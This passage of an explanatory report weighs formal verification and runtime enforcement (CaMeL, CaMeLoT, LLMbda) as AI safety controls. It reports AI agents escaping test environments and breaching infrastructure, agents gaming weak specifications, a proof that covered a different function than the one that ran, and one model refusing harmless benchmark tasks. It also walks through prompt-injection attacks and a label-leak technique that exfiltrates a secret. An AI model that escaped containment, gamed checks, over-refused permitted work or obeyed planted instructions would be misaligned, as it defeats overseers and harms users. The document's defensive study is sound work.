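| Misconfiguration | Internet access left open in a partner's test environment; credentials exposed online | Sometimes: a checker can compare a network's settings with a written rule, but it cannot make people keep passwords secret |
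| Missing policy | Customer safeguards not extended to internal tests; early warnings not passed on; no effective limit on a model with intended internet access | No |

Even for flawed software, the answer depends on what the specification requires. A service that stores a file for one user and lets another read it may be working exactly as its makers intended, so a proof of ordinary correctness could have left the agents' message board in place. Preventing it would have required a stronger property called non-interference. In its simplest form, this property requires that agent B observe exactly the same things in any two runs of the system that differ only in what agent A does. The seL4 team proved a property of this kind for programs that share one machine. Extending it to a large package service would take much more work, and a company might do better to let agents reach only a small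 verified program that hands out approved packages and accepts nothing in return.

The incident also shows why removing a whole class of flaws is worth more than fixing them one at a time. In early July, OpenAI blocked a route the agents had used and rebuilt the package service, but by its own timeline, agents regained internet access the day the rebuild was complete.

Verification would probably have helped less in the other cases. A formally verified filter between the partner's test environment and the internet could have stopped Claude only if someone had installed it and given it the right rule, which is the step that failed. Verified software at the three organisations might also have kept Claude out, depending on how it got in. At the UK institute, a correct filter would have let the model through, as its operators wanted.

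Measures that take less work than formal verification might have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. It also estimates that its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its existing tools work, and it had refined its monitors with hindsight. Even so, these figures make it hard to argue that only formal verification could have prevented the break-in. A stronger argument for verification is that a verified barrier doesn't depend on a model revealing its plans in writing, as this monitoring does.

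### Do proofs reach the physical world?

Some proponents want proofs to cover more than software. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and the physicist Max Tegmark have argued that machines such as DNA synthesisers, which make genetic material to order, should carry proofs of safety.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, takes them to mean that the machine must prove each sequence safe for humans. He maintains a widely used software-testing tool and is sympathetic to formal methods, but says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. He objects to world models more generally because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to spend that effort working out directly what might go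 wrong.

Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues that a proof applies to symbols and not to the objects they stand for. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used formal tools to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but proved nothing about whether the lander would land safely. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

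Dickson finds accurate models of biology much further out of reach. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the particular body or place it describes. Even then, a buyer would need intrusive inspection to confirm that the machine matched the one in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits.

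Omohundro replies that the critics have misread the proposal. A biosafety board, not the machine, would decide which sequences are safe, and the specification would require the machine to produce only sequences on the board's approved list. A program can check this by comparing letters, without any model of the human body. Another defender of the approach similarly complains that Dickson attacks a far more ambitious proposal than the narrow checks its authors had in mind.

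The approved list is a good solution for that machine, although researchers could not make a new sequence until the board had considered it. It does not solve the problem for the genetic-screening system in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which has to estimate risk from a model of disease. Hatfield-Dodds's and Dickson's objections apply fully to that estimate. Proofs can cover a physical danger when people can turn it into a simple rule about a machine's inputs or outputs, as the HACMS geofence did with an aircraft's position. The proofs still depend on the machine's sensors and hardware working as assumed.

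Omohundro also argues more broadly that powerful AI systems will find and exploit any weakness, so a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. He appeals to Gödel's completeness theorem, which he takes to mean that every safety property a system has can be proved. But the theorem guarantees a proof only of statements that hold in every situation consistent with the stated axioms. If the axioms describe the hardware wrongly, the proof does not show that the real system is safe. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that, for any fixed and consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some safe programs cannot be proved safe from those axioms. Omohundro's practical point does not depend on the completeness theorem, because designers who expect capable attackers have good reason to build systems whose safety they can prove.

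### One layer among several

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, makes a more modest case. He regards attempts to verify large neural networks as a dead end, and he does not aim to prove an AI system "correct". He compares formal verification to one slice in a stack of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes and safety depends on the holes not lining up. Attackers can defeat a verified program only through side channels or a fault in the specification, so other defences have to cover those. Dougherty thinks an arbitrarily capable AI system could probably escape from a verified container through a side channel. He expects verification to be most useful while AI systems are very good at writing proofs but not yet that dangerous.

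This position fits the evidence from HACMS and from 2026 better than a promise of guaranteed safety does. It also helps identify what AI safety funding could add. Australian public research and American military spending produced seL4 and HACMS without such funding. Companies may not pay for enough proofs themselves because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, society has not traditionally held software authors responsible for damage caused by flaws in their code.

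Dougherty argues that very capable AI could justify more protection than ordinary threats would. If the power grid had that extra protection, an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's control might find it much harder to do damage. He also recalls a researcher who works on containing untrusted AI systems asking him to make sure that SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a distant computer, wasn't broken, because the researcher's plans relied heavily on it. SSH is a good target for verification because containment plans depend on it, its specification concerns messages and keys rather than human biology, and a proof would hold whichever AI system was trying to get through.

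## Can checking an AI system's outputs stand in for understanding the system?

Verified infrastructure limits what an opaque AI system can reach, but people also want to use the system's outputs. A bank that receives a payment program from a neural network may be able to find out whether the program is correct without learning anything about the network. With vericoding, the bank would rely on a checked proof that came with the program.

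### Why an untrusted model can do the searching

To write 8,051 as the product of two smaller whole numbers, someone could try dividing it by each prime in turn. The 23rd prime, 83, works and gives 8,051 = 83 × 97. Checking that answer takes one multiplication. The gap between the work of finding an answer and the work of checking it widens as the numbers grow. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no published method would let today's computers recover two well-chosen primes of that size from their product. Multiplication checks the answer equally well whether it came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a neural network.

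Formal proofs have the same asymmetry. A Lean proof breaks down into small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. If a proof has 30 steps and ten rules could apply at each, a blind search has 10³⁰ chains to consider, while Lean's kernel has only 30 steps to check. Neural networks help because they are good at guessing which steps are promising. Their wrong guesses waste computing time but do no other harm as long as the kernel is sound, meaning it accepts a proof only if the statement follows from the stated assumptions.

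*P3* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this arrangement to proof-carrying code, a 1997 scheme in which a program's supplier attaches a proof and the recipient runs a trusted checker. When a language model supplies the program, the hard part is constructing the proof.

Computer scientists have also studied checkers that ask questions. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes interactive proofs, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true, and the verifier sends it random challenges. An honest prover has a high probability of convincing the verifier of a true statement, while a cheating prover has only a small probability of convincing it of a false one. For example, a colour-blind woman holds a red ball and a green ball that she cannot tell apart, and a friend claims that they differ. She hides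 them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks him whether she did. If he could see no difference either, he would have to guess, and he would get all 20 of 20 questions right only about once in a million tries.

These guarantees hold whatever the prover's aims are, so they appeal to people who cannot read a network's aims from its weights. But they cover only the statement that was proved. A model that has written a thousand valid proofs may still write a faulty program, so someone has to check every output. A proof about a finished program also doesn't show what else the model did while writing it. Rules that apply while an agent acts have to cover that.

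### What a sorting function has to promise

The specification gap remains, even for a task as simple as sorting. Suppose an engineer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers but specifies only that the output must be in order: for any two positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]. A function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The proof of this is trivial and valid, so the kernel correctly accepts it.

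The missing condition concerns the relation between output and input. For the input [3, 1, 3], the correct answer is [1, 3, 3], but several plausible conditions still let wrong answers through:

| Specification | Wrong outputs that still pass |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [ ], [7, 8] |
| In order, and every output value occurs in the input | [ ], [1] |
| In order, and input and output contain the same values | [1, 3], [1, 1, 3] |
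| In order, and every value occurs as often in the output as in the input | None |

With the last version, a reviewer can ignore the code and the proof, but she still has to read both conditions and every definition they use. If the list contains names, she has to know what "≤" means, because a comparison by character codes puts Émile after Zoë. If the specification is limited to lists of up to 1,000 items, the proof doesn't cover longer ones. If a hospital sorts patients by urgency, she may want equally urgent patients to stay in order of arrival, which neither condition requires.

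The specification also leaves out running time. A function that tried every arrangement of the list until it found one in order would pass. A list of 20 different items has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements.

Experts miss gaps in specifications too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a Dafny specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". But an empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require the common elements to appear in the result. An automated test found the omission.

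### From short functions to textbook algorithms

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), the largest early test of vericoding, contains 12,504 specifications in Lean, Dafny and Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. A model usually had five attempts at each task and received the checker's error messages after each failure. The paper's headline success rates are 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, but these count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, and the best single model in each language did considerably worse.

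Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and some were easier than they should have been. The researchers inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

The tasks also differed between languages, so the gap between Dafny and Lean might have reflected the tasks more than the tools. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) avoids this problem by using equivalent specifications for 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. Its scores also exclude solutions that passed the verifier but cheated or used a simpler algorithm than the one required.

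| Language | Bursuc and colleagues: any of nine models | Same test: best single model | Zhao and colleagues: Gemini 3 Flash | Same test: GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% | 40% | 43% |
| Verus | 44% | 31% | 25% | 12% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% | 8% | 12% |

Dafny was still the easiest language, since it finds much of the proof automatically. But models did much worse on these algorithms than on the short functions of 2025, because many of the algorithms depend on a property of a whole data structure. A red-black tree, for example, stores items in a branching structure and stays fast because every path from top to bottom passes the same number of "black" nodes. It is fairly easy to prove that one small rearrangement keeps neighbouring items in order, but a proof that an insertion keeps the tree balanced has to cover every path.

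Scores on the Lean version rose quickly. In August 2026, Li and colleagues reported 48% for Claude Opus 4.7 with a method that makes the model plan the program and its proof together. The same model scored 39% with ordinary Lean tools, so most of the improvement since February probably came from newer models, better tools and a budget of up to $30 and three hours per task.

One example of planning code and its proof together is writing a function that returns the largest number in a list. One version compares the first number with the largest of the rest, and the proof can follow the same pattern. Another version goes through the list and keeps a running maximum. It is shorter, but its proof needs an extra fact about every possible starting value, which is not in the specification. If a model writes the code first, the need for this fact may become apparent only after the proof has failed.

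Li and colleagues also built tasks from 108 open-source libraries, with specifications that connect several functions. One specification requires that a stored setting come back unchanged when the program looks it up. The best result on these tasks was only 22%.

### Why the best agent proved most specifications but finished only 27 of 43 projects

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, was a larger test of whole projects. The researchers translated parts of 43 real software projects into Lean, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. An agent had 90 minutes per project to write every function and prove every specification. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. On ten projects, no agent succeeded, even when the researchers supplied the code and asked only for proofs.

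GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. If its failures had been spread randomly across specifications, it would have completed almost no projects, because the average project has 63 specifications and 0.873⁶³ is about 0.0002, or one in 5,000. It completed 27 projects because its failures were concentrated, with four projects accounting for 224 of the 343 specifications it failed to prove.

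Failures cluster because the hard specifications in a project often depend on the same missing idea. In one project, a piggy bank that runs as a program on a blockchain, every agent proved the same 17 of the 23 specifications. Each of those 17 concerns a single operation. For example, an attempt to insert a negative amount must fail. The other six concern every state the program can reach after any series of operations. One of them requires the recorded balance to match the money the program holds.

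An agent can't prove this by checking every case, because a series of operations can be arbitrarily long. It needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after each operation. In a simplified piggy bank, both balances start at zero, each deposit adds the same amount to both, and smashing the bank empties both, so the balances match after any number of operations. For a real program, the invariant usually has to be stronger than the specification, and finding it is the difficult part.

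Agents that completed a project wrote general helper theorems and reused them. In 80 of the 82 complete solutions, at least one helper served several specifications. When the other agents also had to write the code, their runs succeeded 84% of the time on specifications that needed no helper and 51% of the time on those that needed a chain of four or more. Library learning addresses a very similar problem in program synthesis.

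Whole projects are the fairer measure for a user who needs working software. A specification may be unproven only because the agent ran out of time, but the code may also be wrong. The scores probably understate what was possible by October 2026, since newer models had appeared and some agents were still writing proofs when their 90 minutes ended.

GPT-5.5's runs cost only about $106 per completed project, including the cost of projects it failed to finish, although the researchers estimated part of that total. People spent between several hours and a few days preparing each project, much of it reviewing the translations and specifications. Human work on specifications may therefore already cost more than the proofs.

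### Who checks the specification?

Vero includes a real case like the sorting function that tries every arrangement. One project assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and its original code used an efficient method that took 409 lines in Lean. Three agents replaced it with a 164-line program that tries every possible assignment. The program passed all 19 specifications, which defined the correct assignment but didn't limit the running time. With 20 workers and 20 jobs, it would again have to try about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possibilities.

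Ye and colleagues also used agents to look for errors in the specifications. An agent could submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet, that several specifications contradicted each other, or that the original code violated one. This exposed 38 defects in nine of the 43 projects before the final test, and almost all of them were mistranslations or missing conditions.

One defect involved Base64, a way of writing data as text that uses "=" as padding. One specification required a function to recognise "=" as padding, and another required it to reject every character in a range that included "=", so no function could satisfy both. Human reviewers had missed the conflict, but GPT-5.5 proved it.

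Such proofs expose specifications that require too much or the wrong thing, but not those that only require too little. For example, every correct sorting function meets the specification "the output is in order", so there is no contradiction for an agent to prove.

Lahiri describes a test for weak specifications in which the tester takes a correct example, makes its output wrong, and checks whether the specification rejects it. For example, sorting [3, 1, 3] should give [1, 3, 3], so the tester changes the output to [1, 3]. The specification that requires only sorted order accepts [1, 3] and so fails the test.

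In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to specifications that models wrote themselves. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-competition site, and asked models to turn the plain-language descriptions into formal specifications. The tests of these specifications included inputs that contestants had designed to break rivals' programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 78% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex for 58% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51%.

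Models could often solve problems that they could not specify. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote correct Python programs for 153 of the 187 problems whose specifications it had got wrong. When asked to review its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 faulty ones. The 78% figure may be too high, because a specification can pass every available test and still be wrong. Competition problems are also described more precisely than most requests for software.

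When a request is vague, Lahiri points out, only the user can say which reading is right. "Remove the duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]" could mean keeping one 2, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing both, which gives [1, 3, 4]. TiCoder, one of the systems he reviews, has a model write several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about those cases. In a study of 15 professional developers, correct judgments of AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests that a few well-chosen examples can be easier to review than a page of logic.

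This method works only when the user knows the right answer to each example. If a model writes both the specification and the code and hides a weakness in them, it could also choose examples that don't reveal the weakness, so someone else would have to choose the examples.

### Mathematics, and OpenAI's manuscripts

Mathematics suits this kind of checking unusually well, because a theorem is often far shorter than its proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a collection of AI-produced results whose files list twelve main statements. Someone checking whether the Lean version matches the intended results can read those statements instead of 249 pages. The collection's files give its status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

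The reader must also check the definitions. Goldbach's conjecture is the unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a model accidentally defined "prime" to include every odd number, the proof would take one line, since any even number n equals 1 + (n − 1). The kernel would accept it because the statement would be true under that definition.

Axioms, which are statements that the author asks Lean to assume without proof, need the same attention. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) accepted that an axiom might sometimes stand in for an earlier result that is too hard to verify, but argued that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

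In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many, but not all, came with formal proofs in Lean. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI said the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

If a manuscript's main result has a Lean proof, a mathematician can concentrate on the statement, the definitions and any extra axioms. Otherwise, somebody has to follow the whole argument, and few people may be qualified to do so. A model can now produce such arguments faster than referees can read them, which makes machine-checked proofs more valuable than they would be for a single paper.

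### When the checker itself is wrong

A flaw in the kernel could make any of these proofs worthless, and the Lean project fixed two such flaws in July 2026. Each could let a maliciously constructed proof establish any statement, including a false one. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, the flaw fixed on 22 July. That flaw did not affect the procedure that Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

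The flaw that the project fixed on 28 July was more serious because it defeated that procedure too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) credits Ramana Kumar with discovering it. Nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean proofs, did not share this flaw but had recently contained a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. According to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, nanoda's developers had fixed their flaw a week before anyone reported Lean's. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would therefore have rejected the proof.

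Independent checkers help because an attacker has to defeat all of them with the same proof. But two checkers can still fail together, because different programmers may find the same parts of the logic difficult, and one capable model can search both checkers for flaws. After the July fixes, the Lean project said it would invest in more independent checkers and more testing.

An honest mistake in a proof is very unlikely to trigger flaws like these. The danger comes from a prover that looks for them, and training can produce one unintentionally, because rewarding accepted proofs also rewards getting round the checker. While developing Vero, Ye and colleagues found a submission whose proof was about one function while the compiled program ran another. The program's answers matched the original's on 20,440 test cases, so ordinary testing would have passed it, but the proof guaranteed nothing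 about the code that ran. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported a flaw in Lean, outside the kernel, that could also make a nonsensical proof appear valid.

These episodes weaken the claim that users need to trust only a tiny kernel. But a flawed checker is still much easier to deal with than a flawed network. People can find and correct the fault in the checker's code, and computers can then recheck every stored proof. Nobody can repair an opaque network's judgement so precisely, or be sure afterwards that the repair worked.

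### Advice, persuasion and research judgement

Much of what people want from AI has no specification that a kernel could check an answer against. Suppose a patient asks a model whether to have an operation. A program can check parts of the answer, such as whether a drug dose is below the permitted limit or whether a clinical trial reported the number the model quotes. But good advice also depends on what the patient values and how she will respond to surgery. A hospital could adopt a formal rule, such as recommending the operation when it adds at least a year to life expectancy. A proof could then show that the model had applied the rule, but doctors could still dispute the rule and the estimate of life expectancy.

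Persuasion is difficult to check because a misleading text can consist entirely of true statements. For example, an investment fund might gain 30% in its first year and 25% in its second, then lose 40% in its third, leaving an investor who put in £100 with £97.50. An advertisement that mentioned only the first two years would pass a check of every fact in it. A regulator could require funds to publish all their annual returns, but nobody can list in advance everything a reader needs to know on every subject. The harm lies in what readers come to believe, and no model of human belief is accurate enough to support a proof about that.

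A Lean proof can establish that a theorem is true, but mathematicians still have to judge which of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts matter. Safety researchers also need this kind of judgement when a model suggests which experiments to run. Suppose it proposes ten sensible experiments but leaves out the one most likely to reveal a fault in the model itself. All the code it writes for the ten could come with valid proofs, and the researchers would notice the omission only if they thought of the missing experiment themselves.

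A person could instead question the model, as the verifier does in an interactive proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly. Zhang and Sedoc (2025), who proposed an earlier version of the idea, also assumed that the rounds of questioning were independent.

Repeated review is much less reliable when the rounds aren't independent. If a reviewer has an even chance of missing a flaw in each of ten independent rounds, she will miss it in all ten only once in 1,024 cases. But if she misses it because she doesn't understand the statistics involved, she will probably miss it every time, and the extra rounds will add little. They may even give a persuasive model more chances to convince her.

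Researchers could also train another network to do the checking. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that earlier schemes, including "self-proving" models that demonstrate the correctness of their answers, relied on hand-designed verifiers. A learned verifier could handle questions that nobody can formalise, but it would itself be opaque. When GPT-5.3 Codex reviewed specifications, it missed about a quarter of the faulty ones, even though a test could expose their errors. Such tests rarely exist for errors of advice or judgement, so anyone relying on a model to catch them needs evidence about the model itself, from its past record, its behaviour in experiments or its internal computations.

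## Can explicit programs control what an opaque agent is allowed to do?

When an AI agent acts directly through tools, there may be no finished program for a proof checker to examine. Runtime enforcement instead puts a small explicit program between the agent and its tools. The agent proposes an action, and the program permits, alters or refuses it. For example, a company's program might permit orders from known suppliers, reduce any order that exceeds a spending limit, and refuse payments to new accounts.

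Much of this work responds to prompt injection. A language model receives its user's request and the emails or web pages it reads as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions that an attacker has planted in an email. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a filter that catches 99% of such attacks is still a failure. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison prefers rules that work even when nobody recognises the attack.

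### Sending Bob the document he asked for

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

A language model, here called the planner, sees only the user's request. It turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of Python, roughly like this:

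```
notes    = find_latest_notes()
address  = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
title    = ask_reader("the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_from_drive(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Another model, the reader, carries out the two "ask_reader" steps. It receives the notes but has no tools and can only return a value. An interpreter runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the interpreter also labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

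Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the agent to forward the user's whole inbox. The reader may try to follow the instruction, but it has no tool for forwarding anything. The planner could have added a forwarding step, but it never receives the notes. Untrusted text therefore cannot add steps to the program, a property called control-flow integrity.

A subtler attacker writes in the notes that Bob has a new email address. The reader returns the attacker's address, and the program, though unchanged, would send the document there. An earlier design by Willison, which had a planner and a reader but no labels, was vulnerable to this attack. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the notes. If the policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user to approve it.

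CaMeL gives a genuine address in the notes the same label as a forged one, so it also holds up the legitimate email if Bob isn't already among the user's trusted contacts.

The attacker could also leave the address alone and change the document's name to that of the salary list. A policy can block the email if Bob is not allowed to read the salary list. If he is allowed, the wrong document goes out, because the policy can check whether Bob may receive a file but not whether he asked for it.

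### Tasks lost and tokens spent

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 harmless tasks in a simulated office, chat service, bank and travel agency, where testers can plant malicious instructions. Reported completion rates vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports a rate of 67%. *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that no attack succeeded against CaMeL but that it completed only 30% of the harmless tasks.

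Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, with its policies on and no attacks. It completed 49 of the 97 tasks, blocked 26, and ran faulty plans on the other 22. A stronger planner might have avoided many of the 22 failures, but the 26 blocked tasks were due to the policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on the policy checks halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed.

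CaMeL also uses more tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task. The increase depends heavily on how often the planner runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and found that CaMeL's method, which runs the planner once, used 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Fides, a related design that calls the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

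### When one agent's data becomes another agent's instructions

Companies increasingly use teams of agents, in which an orchestrator divides a task among specialists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) shows that protecting each agent separately is not enough. In its demonstration, a user asks the team to send a summary of some job applications to a colleague called Julie, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database.

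The database agent and the orchestrator correctly handle the planted text as untrusted data. But the orchestrator puts the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats that message as a request from its user. The notification agent's planner therefore reads the attacker's instruction and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outside address.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data in named variables, which the receiving planner can use in its program but cannot read.

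Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both versions on a form of AgentDojo adapted for teams, with 949 attacked runs per model in each setting. They used no policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating instructions from data.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed: no defence / CaMeL in each agent / multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded: same order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91% / 84% / 84% | 1.5% / 0% / 0% |
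| GPT-5.5 | 87% / 73% / 66% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% / 38% / 25% | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% / 42% / 27% | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% / 13% / 7% | 2.1% / 0% / 0% |

The task figures for Claude Fable 5 leave out the many harmless tasks that it refused, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

Better neural models reduce the defence's drawbacks, because they write better plans. The defence also seems less necessary for them, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. But those attacks were fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people adapted their attacks and had some success against every frontier model. A structural rule is most useful against attackers like these, who keep trying new wording until something works.

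### Losing a label

CaMeL's policies depend on correct labels, and Garby and colleagues found that a program can lose one. Suppose an attacker wants to learn whether an account holds more than £10,000. CaMeL would block a program that checked the balance and emailed the attacker if it was high enough, because the decision to send depends on a secret. A longer program gets round this. It starts with two public values, A and B, both set to true:

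1. If the balance is above £10,000, set A to false.
2. If A is true, set B to false.
3. If B is true, send the email.

When the balance is high, step 1 changes A and CaMeL labels A as secret. Step 2 then does nothing, so B stays true and public, and the email goes out. When the balance is low, step 2 sets B to false and no email goes out. Either way, the attacker learns whether the balance is high. CaMeL labels a value when an instruction changes it, but here B reveals that the balance is high by staying unchanged. Security researchers described this kind of leak decades ago.

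The other leak comes from the ordinary, unlabelled code that restarts a CaMeL program after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and twenty such facts are enough to identify a balance among about a million possible values.

Garby and colleagues responded with a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every operation carries labels forward. They proved in Lean that its programs have a form of non-interference, meaning that changing a secret cannot change the probabilities of what an outsider observes, except by affecting whether the program finishes. Programmers can still make exceptions to the rules about untrusted data, but they must write each one explicitly, so a reviewer can find it.

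The interpreter in the proof is the same program that calls the language model. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent built this way completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

### Checking a plan before it runs

A policy that runs only when an agent calls a tool can't detect that the agent failed to make a required call. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example from a team that handles security alerts. An agent that opens an incident ticket must later resolve it or pass it to the response team. If the agent opens a ticket and stops, it breaks this rule even though each call it made may have been acceptable.

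Their system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any of it runs. It turns the planner's program into a finite-state machine, a map of the points the program can reach and the possible steps between them. Someone states the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time:

Always (ticket opened ⇒ Eventually (ticket resolved or escalated))

A model checker then examines every path on the map. If the plan opens a ticket but closes it only when the alert is serious, the model checker returns the other branch, which leaves the ticket open, as a counterexample. CaMeLoT describes that path to the planner in ordinary language, and the planner rewrites the program.

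The map omits the conditions that decide which branch a program takes and how often a loop repeats. It therefore includes some paths the program could never take, and CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

In one test, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL was not designed to express, so the score doesn't measure how often real agents break such rules.

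CaMeLoT could also express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo. Excluding tasks where both systems let a faulty plan through, they agreed on whether to allow or block the plan in 59 of 75 cases. Most disagreements involved facts that exist only while a program runs, such as who can open a shared file at that moment, so CaMeL's own checks are still necessary.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

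Control engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. A sophisticated controller may run a machine better than a simple one but be too complicated to prove safe. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets the sophisticated controller run the machine as long as a simple, verified backup could still take over safely. A monitor determines when to switch to the backup. The geofence on the HACMS helicopter was a monitor of this general kind.

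Suppose a neural network is driving a cart towards a wall. The monitor checks every T seconds. The cart is d metres from the wall and moving at speed v. It can accelerate by at most a, and its brakes can always slow it by at least b. In the worst case, the network accelerates as hard as possible until the next check, and only then does the backup brake. The monitor can safely leave the network in charge for another T seconds if

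vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b ≤ d

The first two terms are the distance the cart covers before the next check, and the last is its braking distance. At 10 metres per second, with a = 2, b = 5 and T = 0.1, the cart needs about 11.4 metres to stop. The result holds however badly the network drives, so it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the network.

Engineers still have to understand the cart well enough to have correct values for its acceleration, braking and delay. The monitor also needs accurate readings of distance and speed, or at least limits on their errors. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the cart needs about 21.8 metres to stop, and a monitor that still used the dry value could let it hit the wall at about 7 metres per second. For more complicated machines, engineers have to work out which situations the backup can recover from, sometimes with a Lyapunov function. If people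 can step in front of the machine, they also need limits on how people move.

Software agents rarely come with such a model, since no equation predicts what someone will do with a confidential file. They often lack a safe fallback too. Refusing the next action is the closest equivalent to braking, but it can leave a job half done. For example, an agent moving customer records may have deleted the old copies before writing the new ones. Databases can often undo an unfinished series of changes, which provides a fallback, but there is no reliable way to undo a sent email.

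### Who writes the rules, and what can get round them?

CaMeL's creators acknowledge that users have to write and maintain its policies. Users may also tire of approval requests and start agreeing to everything. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. They recommend dedicated policy languages, in which a rule such as "share only within the company" can apply to many tools. Nikolaou and colleagues list several systems that offer agent developers something similar. For example, Progent lets developers restrict the arguments of each tool call, and AgentSpec lets them write their own rules for tool use.

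Models can help write the rules. Nikolaou and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 choose from a fixed set of rule types, which ordinary code then turned into temporal logic. The model identified exactly the required actions for 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Its rules for the other 12 tasks were also well formed, so checking their form would not have revealed the mistakes, which is another example of the specification gap.

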